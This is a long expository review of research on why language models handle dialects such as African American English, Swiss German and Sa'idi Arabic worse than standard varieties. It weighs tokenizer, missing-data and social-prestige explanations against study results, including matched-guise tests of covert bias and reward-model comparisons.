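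A model learns more easily that "hot" now means "cold" than that "boots" is now "poodz". "Hot" and "cold" are both single units with well-trained vectors, so the model only has to use them differently, but it receives "poodz" in three pieces, "p", "ood" and "z". Srivastava and Chiang conclude that results on altered spelling approach a plateau and that more data is therefore "not the solution". For new words and meanings, they conclude that a large amount of data does bring a breakthrough.

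The conclusion about new words supports the missing-data view and is consistent with image generators learning "brinjal" from examples. The conclusion about spelling is weaker. Three sizes of training set give only two increases to compare, which is too few to establish a plateau. The largest set holds about half a million words, far fewer than a pretraining collection. Two of the changes that break words into pieces, Pig Latin and separate letters, still gained 8 and 10 points with the last increase in training data, so fragments alone do not stop a model from learning.

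Each score also comes from a single run. BERT's score for dropped endings fell from 32.3 to 28.9 when the data increased tenfold and then rose to 37.6, which suggests that chance alone can move a result by several points. In another run, a rise of 3.5 points could easily have been 7 points or zero.

The fine-tuning method may have caused part of the plateau. To save computation, Srivastava and Chiang adjusted only the parts of the model that control how it combines information from different words. The vectors for "p", "ood" and "z" therefore stayed the same however many sentences the model saw, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have changed them. The test was also harder for respelled words because the model had to produce the new spelling piece by piece, while people who type in dialect mostly need the system to understand their spelling.

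Srivastava and Chiang deliberately chose BERT, a small model from 2018, because its training data could not have included their altered text. That makes the experiment cleaner but less relevant to the chatbots of 2026. The experiment also replaced words with their opposites, which no real dialect does. The results are good evidence that spelling differences take more data to learn than vocabulary differences do, but they do not establish that no amount of data would be enough.

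### Taking the tokenizer away

If splitting words into fragments causes the gap, splitting both varieties the same way should shrink it. Yang tested this in August 2026 on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using the reasoning problems that exist in both Standard American English and African American English (AAE). Each model answered the problems twice, once with its normal tokenizer and once with every word cut into single letters. Language models can still read text split this way, though less well.

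The gap in accuracy persisted, widening in five models and narrowing in four, which is what chance would produce. With either kind of splitting, the models also predicted the next unit with less certainty when processing the AAE version in 93% of the pairs. Yang states in the introduction that the letter-by-letter method narrowed this difference, but reports no consistent narrowing in the results.

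This result counts heavily against the view that the tokenizer alone causes the gap, but the test removed the tokenizer only when the models were used, not during training. All nine models had been trained entirely on normal units, so whatever they had failed to learn about "buildin'" was already fixed in their weights. A model trained on single letters from the start might have no gap, but Yang did not train one.

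The rest of the study looked for the gap in later stages of the process, beginning with pretraining. A language model in training predicts each next unit, and its loss is a penalty for giving the right one too little probability:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next unit)

All nine base models, which had only been pretrained, had a higher average loss on AAE than on the standard version. The average difference was about 0.56 nats (natural-log units). Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the models typically gave the correct next unit of text about 1.75 times as much probability in the standard version as in the AAE version.

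Yang then asked what each version would teach a model. A training example produces a gradient, a list that gives the direction and size of the change to each number in the model. Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradients a and b point the same way, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction and 0 meaning no relation:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity between what a model learned from a problem in Standard American English and from the same problem rewritten in African American English (AAE) averaged 0.35. For two unrelated problems, both in Standard American English, the average was 0.57. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters from a Standard American English problem gave a similarity of 0.36 with the original, so rewriting a problem in AAE changed what the model learned about as much as the deletions did.

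The figure of 0.57 needs careful interpretation because the unrelated problems came from the same benchmark. Many of its planning problems share stock instructions, and shared wording makes their gradients more similar. A model that learns by predicting the next word will also learn different things from different words, even when the meaning is the same. Still, the result shows that an example in one dialect transfers poorly to the other, so a model trained on the standard version of an example does not automatically learn the AAE version.

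Developers commonly use a reward model to score a language model's answers and steer its training after pretraining. Yang gave ten reward models the same problem in standard English and AAE, followed by the same correct answer, so a fair model should have scored the two equally. Eight of the ten scored one dialect higher by a statistically significant margin, but which dialect scored higher varied. Taken together, the models gave higher scores to standard English on algorithm problems and to AAE on logic and planning. One 8-billion-parameter reward model from the institute Ai2 scored standard English higher when built on a base model, but AAE higher when built on a version trained to follow instructions.

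The results were different again for single words. When the reward models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, they gave higher marks to units found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", than to units found only in standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is an odd test, since "Calculate" is a poor answer in any dialect. The preferences on whole problems were also small. Yang cites earlier research that found reward models biased against AAE, but on this evidence the more obvious fault is that the scores change direction with the topic, so they cannot be relied on to correct a gap left by pretraining.

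In the last comparison, which was of the models' answers, rewriting problems in AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while character noise and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23. AAE looked much like noise inside the models, yet it lowered accuracy more. Part of the reason may be that people rewrote the AAE problems, and a rewrite can lose a detail or make a condition less explicit, which random typos usually do not. The small drop from translation is more surprising, because Yang's translations ranged from French to Khmer and Yorùbá, and language models see far less Khmer than English of any kind. If scarcity alone decided accuracy, translation into Khmer should have lowered it more than AAE did. This result is unexpected enough that someone should repeat it before anyone builds on it.

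Yang concludes that the gap arises at every stage of building a language model, but the measurements show only that it is present at every stage. Because the stages follow one another, a single early cause could affect them all. If AAE was rare in the pretraining text, for example, the model would predict it badly, which would explain the higher loss. The model would also have more to learn from each AAE example, and different things, which could explain the gradients. It would later answer AAE questions less accurately. A shortage of AAE data could explain nearly everything Yang found except the results for translation.

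The study cannot rule out this view because it trained no models, as Yang acknowledges. All of its evidence comes from finished models, so it could not vary their training data. The evidence does count against the idea that fitting a better tokenizer to an existing model would remove the gap. It leaves open whether the same models would have had a gap if they had been trained on more AAE.

### Grammar that costs accuracy

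Tokenizers have most trouble with spelling, but dialects also differ in grammar. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which grammatical features lower models' scores. They rewrote questions in six English dialects using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies linguists' rules to standard sentences. "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" with the full set of African American English rules, or "She always studying" with only the zero copula rule, which drops the verb "to be". They gave the questions to Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, and left the answer options in standard English.

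On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, AAE lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, depending on the model, and Singaporean English lowered it by 3.1 to 5.6. Pan and colleagues put more weight on a second calculation, which counts only the questions that a model answered correctly in standard English. On those questions, AAE lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points.

The second calculation exaggerates the gap. It keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly in the standard, so the model's standard score is 100% by definition and its dialect score cannot be higher. It leaves out the questions that the model got wrong in the standard but right in the dialect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in the standard and 34.2% in AAE, so it had no gap. When only the questions it got right in the standard are counted, it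 appears to lose 15.6 points. A model that scores 34% with four options is often guessing, and its guesses can change with the wording.

The finding about grammar rests on the second calculation. Pan and colleagues tested three features shared by several dialects: the zero copula, "y'all" for "you", and existential "it", as in "It's a school on this street" for "There's a school on this street". For each feature, they rewrote the questions to which it applied, changing that feature alone, and compared the loss with the loss from the dialect's full set of rules. Each feature produced at least 45% of the full loss on those questions, and between 64% and 85% for the American dialects.

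Existential "it" could well mislead a model, because a reader of standard English will look for something that "it" refers to. It is harder to see why "y'all" would make a science question difficult, and some of the measured drop in accuracy is probably random changes in answers that the calculation counts as losses. The most useful result may be that some features matter more than others. Leaving out "the" rarely did any harm, while moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered accuracy in every model. Nine of the 20 rules that significantly lowered accuracy in all the models and tests belong to more than one dialect, so a fix for one dialect might help others.

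These results also weaken the argument that tokenizers cause the gap. For all three models, scores fell most on Singaporean English, both on BoolQ and on a set of science questions. Yet when Yang ran tokenizers on text from the same rewriting program, Singaporean and Indian English needed fewer tokens than standard English. Longer token sequences therefore don't explain why these models do worse on Singaporean English.

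Pan and colleagues allow that dialect grammar may be rare in the training data, and they do not claim that the models' design is at fault. They also note earlier work in which AAE written by people caused larger losses than text from Multi-VALUE. Their figures for whole dialects may therefore be too low in this respect, although the second calculation makes them too high in another.

### Narrowing the gap without a dialect corpus

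One prediction of the model-design view is easy to test. If a model already has the knowledge it needs and fails only because dialect forms are unfamiliar, changing how it trains on the standard variety should help dialect speakers, even without dialect data.

Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, made models less dependent on exact spelling by adding typos to their standard-language training text. They made a random one-letter change in 10–15% of the words, so that "is" might become "ius". The typos do not imitate any dialect. With typos in its German training data, a German version of BERT labelled parts of speech in Swiss German with 72.8% accuracy, up from 50.7% without them.

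The model's errors show why training with typos worked. The Swiss German article *d* corresponds to the German *die* ("the"). In the German training data, *d* occurred only as a French word, so the model labelled it as foreign. The model had also learned to label unknown words as names or adjectives. After training with typos, it relied more on the neighbouring words and recognised *d* as an article more often.

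Srivastava and Chiang used much more noise in 2023. In the heaviest setting, they altered every word and trained the model on five copies of the data, one clean and four with different kinds of typo. The table shows that setting's results on voice assistant requests and tweet sentiment, along with results for DADA, a method for English grammar.

| Method and test | Dialect score | Standard score | Gap in points |
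|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, Swiss German requests | 74.9 → 95.3 | 98.2 → 99.0 | 23.3 → 3.7 |
| Typos, South Tyrolean requests | 59.5 → 90.5 | 98.2 → 99.0 | 38.7 → 8.5 |
| Typos, Neapolitan requests | 79.9 → 91.0 | 97.5 → 96.6 | 17.6 → 5.6 |
| Typos, sentiment of Peruvian tweets | 49.6 → 45.3 | 66.9 → 67.2 | 17.3 → 21.9 |
| DADA, five English dialects | 83.0 → 85.6 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 3.5 → 1.5 |

Adding random typos to the training data closed more than four fifths of the gap for Swiss German requests, without worsening performance for standard speakers. This is the best evidence for the model-design view. The typos contain no information about Swiss German, so the model must already have had nearly all it needed to handle those requests.

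The method did not improve results on Peruvian tweets, where the standard was the Spanish of Spain. Srivastava and Chiang offer two reasons. First, requests to a voice assistant often depend on one key word, such as "sunny", which a model trained on typos can recognise in a dialect spelling, but judging whether a tweet is positive takes more than a key word. Second, the Spanish varieties differ mainly in whole words, and training on typos cannot teach a model new words. Even in the German tests, this training does not help a model that has learned *Alarm* to understand *Wecker*, the word used in the Swiss German requests.

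The benefit is smaller in a larger and more recent model. For their 2026 paper, Srivastava and Chiang continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on standard German, Italian and Arabic web text, either clean or altered in one of four ways. They tested it on nine combinations of language and task. On average, dialect scores rose by 3.0 points and standard scores by 0.79, so the gap narrowed by about 2 points.

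A good part of the gain came from training on clean text. On German requests, the dialect average was 61.1 before the extra training, 65.4 after training on clean text, and 71.2 after training on text with typos. On the sentiment of Arabic texts, the figures were 54.5, 59.1 and 59.3. Typos added almost nothing for Arabic, which makes sense because Llama 2 already processes Arabic nearly letter by letter. The model seems to have lacked Arabic data of any kind, a shortage that ordinary newspaper Arabic could partly fill, though the web text may have included some dialect.

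In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) replaced random typos with changes typical of real dialects. Their program creates artificial dialects by shifting sounds to similar ones, altering endings and changing small grammatical words. They fine-tuned translation models on 100,000 sentences in each standard language, altered in these ways, then tested the models on translating dialects and closely related languages into English. Among the varieties that Meta's M2M model had translated badly, the average gain was 11.5 BLEU for relatives of Italian and 5.0 for relatives of Hindi, but only 1.0 for Arabic varieties. Random changes gained at most 0.9 in any group, so realistic changes mattered here, unlike in the tests with voice-assistant requests.

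Bafna and colleagues attribute the poor result for Arabic to its writing system, which often does not show differences in pronunciation. The differences that do appear in writing are in vocabulary, grammar and level of formality, which their program barely imitates. The test sentences were also very close to Modern Standard Arabic, which left little to improve. A second method in the same paper replaces a dialect's small grammatical words with standard ones before translation. It gained 12 BLEU for the relatives of Hindi and 0.8 for Arabic. It needs no labelled sentences, but somebody has to make a word list for each dialect. Bafna and colleagues warn that a translation may still be unusable even after large gains.

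Working on English, Liu, Held and Yang went further towards redesigning the model in *DADA* (2023). They trained nearly 200 adapters, small add-on modules that each handle one grammatical rule, such as the double negative in "He don't have no camera". Another layer learns which adapters to use for each sentence, so nobody has to specify the dialect. The average gap across five dialects fell from about 3.5 points to 1.5 on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

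Most of the reduction in the gap came from the training text rather than the adapters. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the whole model with the same rewritten sentences, the gap was 1.4 points by the same calculation, although scores were slightly lower on standard English and on every dialect except Singaporean English. Multi-VALUE's rules produced both the training and the test sentences, so the model was tested on the same changes it was trained on. Real speakers mix features, spell them in their own ways and use words that no rule covers. The rules are themselves a kind of dialect data, since linguists had to study speakers to write them. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, telling the May 2023 version of ChatGPT that it was a native speaker of AAE, but its average score on AAE tasks fell from 68 to 59.

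Researchers are now trying similar methods on speech. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) alters standard text to resemble a dialect and uses a standard-language voice synthesiser to read it aloud, so it requires no recordings of dialect speakers. The resulting speech can include dialect words, but presumably not much of the accent.

None of these comparisons shows whether such methods can replace real dialect text. Aepli and Sennrich tested this directly for Swiss German by combining their typos with continual pretraining on Swiss German text from the web, which had no labels. These are the percentages of words that the German model labelled correctly:

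| Further pretraining | Clean German examples | German examples with typos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 72.8 |
| Standard German text | 52.1 | 71.1 |
| Swiss German text | 72.1 | 82.1 |

Typos in German text alone helped as much as real Swiss German text alone, so the models' sensitivity to spelling was part of the problem. The lack of Swiss German was also part of it, because using Swiss German text as well as typos added another nine points. More Standard German text made hardly any difference, so those nine points came from the dialect itself. All of the labels in the experiment were on Standard German sentences.

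## The view that the gap reflects how dialect speakers are regarded

Supporters of the social view argue that the standard variety has plenty of text and a tokenizer that fits it because of decisions people made, mostly without meaning to favour it. Missing text and unsuitable tokenizers do not explain why the standard variety has these advantages. People decide which varieties a product will handle, whose speech to record, which web pages to discard and which spellings count as mistakes, and these decisions tend to favour speakers whom a society already respects. Supporters agree that dialect data are scarce, but they treat the scarcity as an effect of dialect speakers' low standing.

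### Who decides what to record

Linguists use the term "language ideologies" for shared beliefs about the worth of different ways of speaking. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes the belief that one variety is inherently better or more correct than the rest as perhaps the most common example. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue that this belief affects training data long before anyone trains a model. When developers discard web pages that contain blocklisted words, they remove a disproportionate amount of non-standard English. Black Americans have historically been overrepresented on Twitter, but hate-speech detectors wrongly flagged their tweets more often than other people's, partly because of biased labels, which kept some of their tweets out of the data.

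Sometimes nobody collects data for a dialect. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) repeats a story from a book by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. An Apple employee who was working on how the voice assistant Siri handled Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked about African American English (AAE). His boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". One second-hand remark is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows how low regard for a dialect's speakers could lead to a shortage of recordings.

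A corpus could still help even if this account of the shortage is right. If the boss had said yes, Siri would presumably have got better at AAE, whatever Apple's managers thought of its speakers. The social view counts against corpora only if there is evidence that some unfairness remains once developers have the data.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly, from representational harm, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognise the group's existence. Of the 146 papers on bias that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers were mostly measuring something other than the unfairness that worried them. Blodgett and colleagues also object that new datasets and better models leave the important decisions with technologists,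 including whether to build a system at all. For example, a recogniser that works well on AAE could make it cheaper to monitor AAE speakers' phone calls.

Worse service is only one of five problems that Smith and colleagues list. Models also treat the standard variety as the default, caricature dialects, let outsiders profit from a community's speech, and suppress dialect altogether. Fixing one problem can worsen another, since a chatbot that always replies in the standard reinforces it as the default, but one that imitates its user may sound like mockery. Smith and colleagues also summarise an earlier test in which native speakers reviewed ChatGPT's replies to standard English and eight other varieties. The speakers rated replies to the other varieties 10% worse for comprehension and 22% worse for demeaning content.

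This view is compatible with building corpora. Smith and colleagues recommend that speakers build and control their own, and give the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned organisation in New Zealand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which Māori speakers recorded more than 300 hours of annotated audio. It used the recordings to build a speech recogniser and set its own rules for protecting the data.

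### The same message in two dialects

If dialect speakers' low standing itself causes harm, a system is likely to rate them unfavourably even when it interprets their words correctly. Social scientists test for this bias in people with the matched-guise technique, which dates from around 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' intelligence, honesty or other traits. In the strictest version, the same person says the same thing in both, so any difference in the ratings must come from the language or dialect.

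Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, a paper in the journal *Nature*, applied the technique to language models. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives the detailed results. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into Standard American English, and put them into sentences such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be'. They then recorded how much probability the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. The association of an adjective x with AAE is:

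association(x) = average over all pairs of log(probability of x after the AAE tweet / probability of x after its translation)

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after an AAE tweet and 0.001 after the translation, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAE. The team also ran the tests on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This comparison is less strict but closer to real use, since speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

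The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked openly about Black people, GPT-4 favoured "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", but the adjectives it associated most with tweets in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The adjectives came from a series of studies in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. In the four models that allowed a comparison, the covert associations with the tweets most closely matched the answers from 1933.

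To test associations with jobs, the team replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE with cooks, soldiers and guards, and standard English with psychologists, professors and economists. Occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of this association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, the figure was 2%, which could be due to chance.

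In the criminal cases, the tweet was the defendant's statement and the only evidence. Each model had to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted" or, for a murderer, between "life" and "death".

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, standard | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
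| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Overall | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so the rates themselves mean little. The differences between the dialects matter more, because there were no proper grounds for any difference. However, the table combines the translated pairs with the unrelated tweets. In the translated pairs alone, AAE raised the conviction rate by 8.5 percentage points and the death sentence rate by 3.0. Much of the overall difference in death sentences therefore came from the unrelated tweets, where the subject matter may have played a part.

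The translations are also imperfect. In one, "finna", which marks the immediate future, became "finally". In another, "guy" replaced a word that is a slur when outsiders use it, and a model might react to the slur rather than the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues therefore tested eight features of AAE separately, in short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". On average across GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, every feature evoked the 1933 stereotypes to a significant degree, which slurs cannot explain.

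They also tested whether unfamiliar text alone would produce the stereotypes. They altered about a quarter of the words in the standard tweets at random and measured stereotype strength, the average association of the 1933 adjectives minus that of the others. It was 0.048 for the garbled tweets and 0.097 for AAE, although the garbled text was much harder for the models to predict. An invented feature, "he am going", had no significant effect. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the garbled text should have produced the strongest stereotypes. This is the best evidence that covert dialect bias is more than a side effect of poor understanding, although random errors still produced about half the effect of AAE.

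A comparison with other dialects is less conclusive. On another set of texts, stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, though the Indian English result could be due to chance. But the adjectives were stereotypes of African Americans, so the test could not detect the different stereotypes people hold about Indians.

### Larger models and human feedback

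Developers might expect the bias to fade as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues compared versions of the same model that differed only in size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The figures for GPT-2 are not comparable with those for the other two model families.

| Family | Perplexity on AAE, smallest → largest | Covert stereotype strength, smallest → largest |
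|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 460 → 296 | 0.087 → 0.089 |
| RoBERTa | 80 → 45 | 0.118 → 0.166 |
| T5 | 89 → 21 | 0.005 → 0.113 |

In the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, larger models predicted African American English (AAE) better but were no less prejudiced. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prejudiced, which is true of RoBERTa and T5 but barely true of GPT-2. A developer who measured only how well these models processed AAE would have seen steady progress.

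Training on human feedback did not reduce covert bias either. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the favourability of the top five adjectives from −2 to 2. When the prompt named Black people, the score rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt contained AAE without naming Black people, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Stereotype strength for AAE rose slightly, also within the range of chance, so the evidence shows that feedback left covert bias in place, but not that it made the bias worse. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and all the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. Sharese King, one of the researchers, said in the University of Chicago's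 *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* that "we don't have a solution yet", and others have since tried to train the bias away.

The difference between open and covert bias does not hold everywhere. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects with their Standard German counterparts. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the bias in its decisions. Calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than giving the model a text in dialect. This may be because developers work hard to suppress open racism but have paid little attention to open prejudice against speakers of German dialects.

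### Reward models and the dialect of an answer

Reward models turn people's preferences into scores, so they are an obvious place to look for a solution to the gap. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025, *Rejected Dialects*) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rule-based programs to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that gave the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

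All 17 models also scored standard text above the same text converted to AAE, often by a wide margin. But when Mire and colleagues used texts written by people, the preference mostly disappeared. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear preference. Most of these texts were the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, so tweets that led language models to produce hostile adjectives did not consistently get low scores from reward models.

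The converted texts may simply have sounded unnatural. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of one program's output at about 3 out of 5, and unlike Hofmann's team, Mire and colleagues did not run a comparison with random errors. The tweets, meanwhile, are unlike the answers that reward models normally score, and Mire's team had to present them without a prompt. Yang's later results on reward models were also mixed. The drop in accuracy is reasonably good evidence of worse service, but the evidence that reward models score text lower because it is in AAE is weak.

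In the last test, the prompt was in AAE and the models scored the same answer in both dialects. All 17 scored the standard answer higher, by nearly as much as when the prompt was also standard. Training with these scores would push a chatbot to answer everyone in the standard dialect. Some AAE speakers may want that. In a study cited by Mire and colleagues, AAE speakers found an AAE chatbot less trustworthy than a standard one.

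Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy may come partly from a lack of AAE in reward models' training data. But they warn that collecting more data is "not a panacea", because racial biases from pretraining can persist.

### Cairo and Upper Egypt

To separate the effect of a dialect's prestige from the effect of scarce data, researchers would need dialects that differ in prestige but not in the amount of data available. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compares two varieties of Egyptian Arabic. Egyptians associate the Cairene dialect with education and modern life, and stereotype Sa'idi, the country's second most spoken dialect, as rural and uneducated.

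Researchers took sentences from a Sa'idi corpus and usually changed one feature, such as a future marker, to its Cairene equivalent. They also made a third version with a meaningless form in the same place. Four of the five models tested gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and the fifth, Meta's Llama 3.1, did so about half the time. Chance would be a third. The models preferred the Cairene version even though the rest of each sentence was still Sa'idi. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi original usually ranked above the meaningless version, so the models did not treat the Sa'idi form as gibberish.

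The effect on answers was smaller. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing one Cairene feature with its Sa'idi equivalent lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points in eight of nine comparisons. Replacing several lowered it by 0.8 to 3.9 points in all nine, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

Eida and colleagues also repeated the calculation from Pan's study, which counts only questions a model got right in the prestigious variety. On one set, the model NileChat appeared to lose 32% of its correct answers when the questions switched from Cairene to Sa'idi. When they ran the calculation in reverse, NileChat lost 31% of its correct Sa'idi answers. Nearly all of the apparent loss came from instability in the model's answers, and the difference in accuracy between the two dialects was half a point.

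The study can't show whether prestige predicts bias after controlling for the amount of data. Cairene has both more prestige and far more text, and the team did not measure how much of each dialect the models had seen. Language models learn to give common forms a high probability, so the difference in the amount of text would by itself produce a preference for Cairene.

Two results fit scarcity of data better than prestige. All the models preferred Modern Standard Arabic to Egyptian Arabic except NileChat, whose developers had continued its pretraining on Egyptian text. The additional Egyptian data apparently outweighed the standard's higher prestige. NileChat still preferred Cairene to Sa'idi, perhaps because most of that Egyptian text was Cairene. When Eida and colleagues compared travel sentences from the MADAR corpus, the models ranked those from Aswan, a city in Upper Egypt, above those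 from Alexandria and Cairo, the opposite of what prestige would predict. The Aswan sentences may be closer to the standard, but Eida and colleagues do not explain the result.

Prestige may still explain the scarcity. Eida and colleagues describe a cycle in which speakers of a stigmatised dialect avoid writing it online, models then learn little of it, and poor results give speakers another reason to avoid writing it. This is plausible, though they did not test it. Training one model on equal amounts of Cairene and Sa'idi text would show whether any preference remained, but they tested only existing models.

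### Which tools dialect speakers want

Whether developers ask dialect speakers what they need can also show how they regard those speakers. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about tools that might be built for them.

| Tool | In favour |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
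| Dialect speech to Standard German text | 61% |
| Dialect speech to dialect text | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Translation from dialect into Standard German | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Dialect text read aloud | 47% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Translation from dialect into a foreign language | 25% |
| Spellchecker for dialect | 25% |

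Respondents generally preferred tools that understand dialect to tools that produce it. Some worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong. Spellcheckers were the least popular, with 59% against them. Most respondents (65%) also opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, and several said they wanted their writing to reflect exactly how people speak where they live.

A corpus of recordings with Standard German transcripts would therefore meet a need of many of these speakers. A corpus that imposes one spelling on a dialect would make scoring easier but might offend the people it is meant to serve. SwissDial's recordings could help with speech recognition, but its builders tested them by training a speech synthesiser, a kind of tool that fewer than half of the respondents wanted.

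Blaschke and colleagues recruited through social media and dialect societies, among other channels, and about a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding them barely changed the ranking. Region made more difference. Among the 46 Swiss respondents, 87% wanted an assistant that understands dialect, while speakers of Low German, from northern Germany, were keener on spellcheckers and translation than other Germans and Austrians were. Most German dialect speakers also speak Standard German, so the results may not apply to dialect speakers who are less comfortable in the standard form of their language.

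### The missing-data reply

Supporters of the missing-data view can reasonably reply to the matched-guise results that covert bias is also a data problem. Hofmann and colleagues themselves trace language models' hostile associations mainly to training text. The web contains mock AAE written to ridicule AAE speakers, and a model can learn the ridicule along with the grammar. Developers filter out much of the open racism, but at the time of the study they had no comparable measures against covert racism. On this view, text in which AAE speakers teach, give medical advice or apply for jobs might reduce the bias.

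This reply concedes that more dialect text alone is not enough. Larger versions of RoBERTa and T5 predicted AAE better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers, even though the training data was the same. The models probably learned both the dialect and the prejudice from the same text, so training on ten times as much AAE from the same websites could also improve prediction while increasing prejudice. Reward models have the same problem, because ratings from people who find AAE offensive would train a model to treat AAE as offensive, however many ratings were collected.

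Covert bias depends on what the text implies about the dialect's speakers, and someone has to choose that text. Supporters of the social view can fairly say that they had this kind of decision in mind. The two sides still disagree about whether a developer can correct the associations by choosing better text while attitudes in society stay the same. Most dialect corpora were not designed to correct them. MADAR's travel sentences, for example, contain little about each dialect's speakers, such as their character or work.

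## When more data can close a gap between groups, in theory

A system makes errors for several reasons, and more examples remove only some of them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) worked out in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* which errors more data can remove when a system serves two groups unequally. They had hospitals and courts in mind, but the argument applies just as well to speakers of a standard variety and a dialect.

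### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a team trains a voice assistant to handle typed requests in Swiss German, using 400 requests labeled with what the user wants. If the team repeated this a hundred times with 400 different requests each time, the hundred systems would make different mistakes. Some samples would contain the word *hüt* ("today") often and others hardly at all, so only some of the systems would correctly interpret a question about today's weather. Variance is the error that comes from individual systems departing from the majority answer. More examples reduce it, because large samples resemble each other more than small ones do. With 40,000 requests in each sample, *hüt* would appear often enough for all hundred systems to recognize it.

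The systems can also all give the same wrong answer. Bias is the error of the majority answer compared with the best possible answer. Suppose the assistant replaces every word with the most similar Standard German word before processing the request. All hundred systems would then turn *luege* ("look") into *lügen* ("lie"). Training on more requests would not help, because the replacement happens before any learning, so the team would have to change the model. An unsuitable tokenizer causes bias in this sense only if its effect remains however much dialect data the model is trained on. If it just slows learning, enough data will make up for it.

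Noise is the error that even the best possible system would make, given its inputs and the labels used to score it. A request may be ambiguous without the rest of the conversation, or the labels may be inconsistent. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026), two people's transcripts of the same recordings of Ikema, a language variety from southern Japan, differed by a word error rate of 46%, so no recogniser could match both. Reducing noise requires better labels or inputs, for example through agreed transcription rules or clearer recordings.

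Chen and colleagues prove that a group's expected error is the sum of these three parts, so the gap between groups 0 and 1 is made up of three differences:

error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a

gap = |(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|

N, B and V are the group's average noise, bias and variance. The proof covers squared error and right-or-wrong classification. In right-or-wrong classification, the averages are weighted, and variance counts as negative wherever the majority answer is wrong, because a system that departs from a wrong answer may be right. The proof does not cover word error rate or BLEU, so for speech recognition and translation the formula is only a useful analogy.

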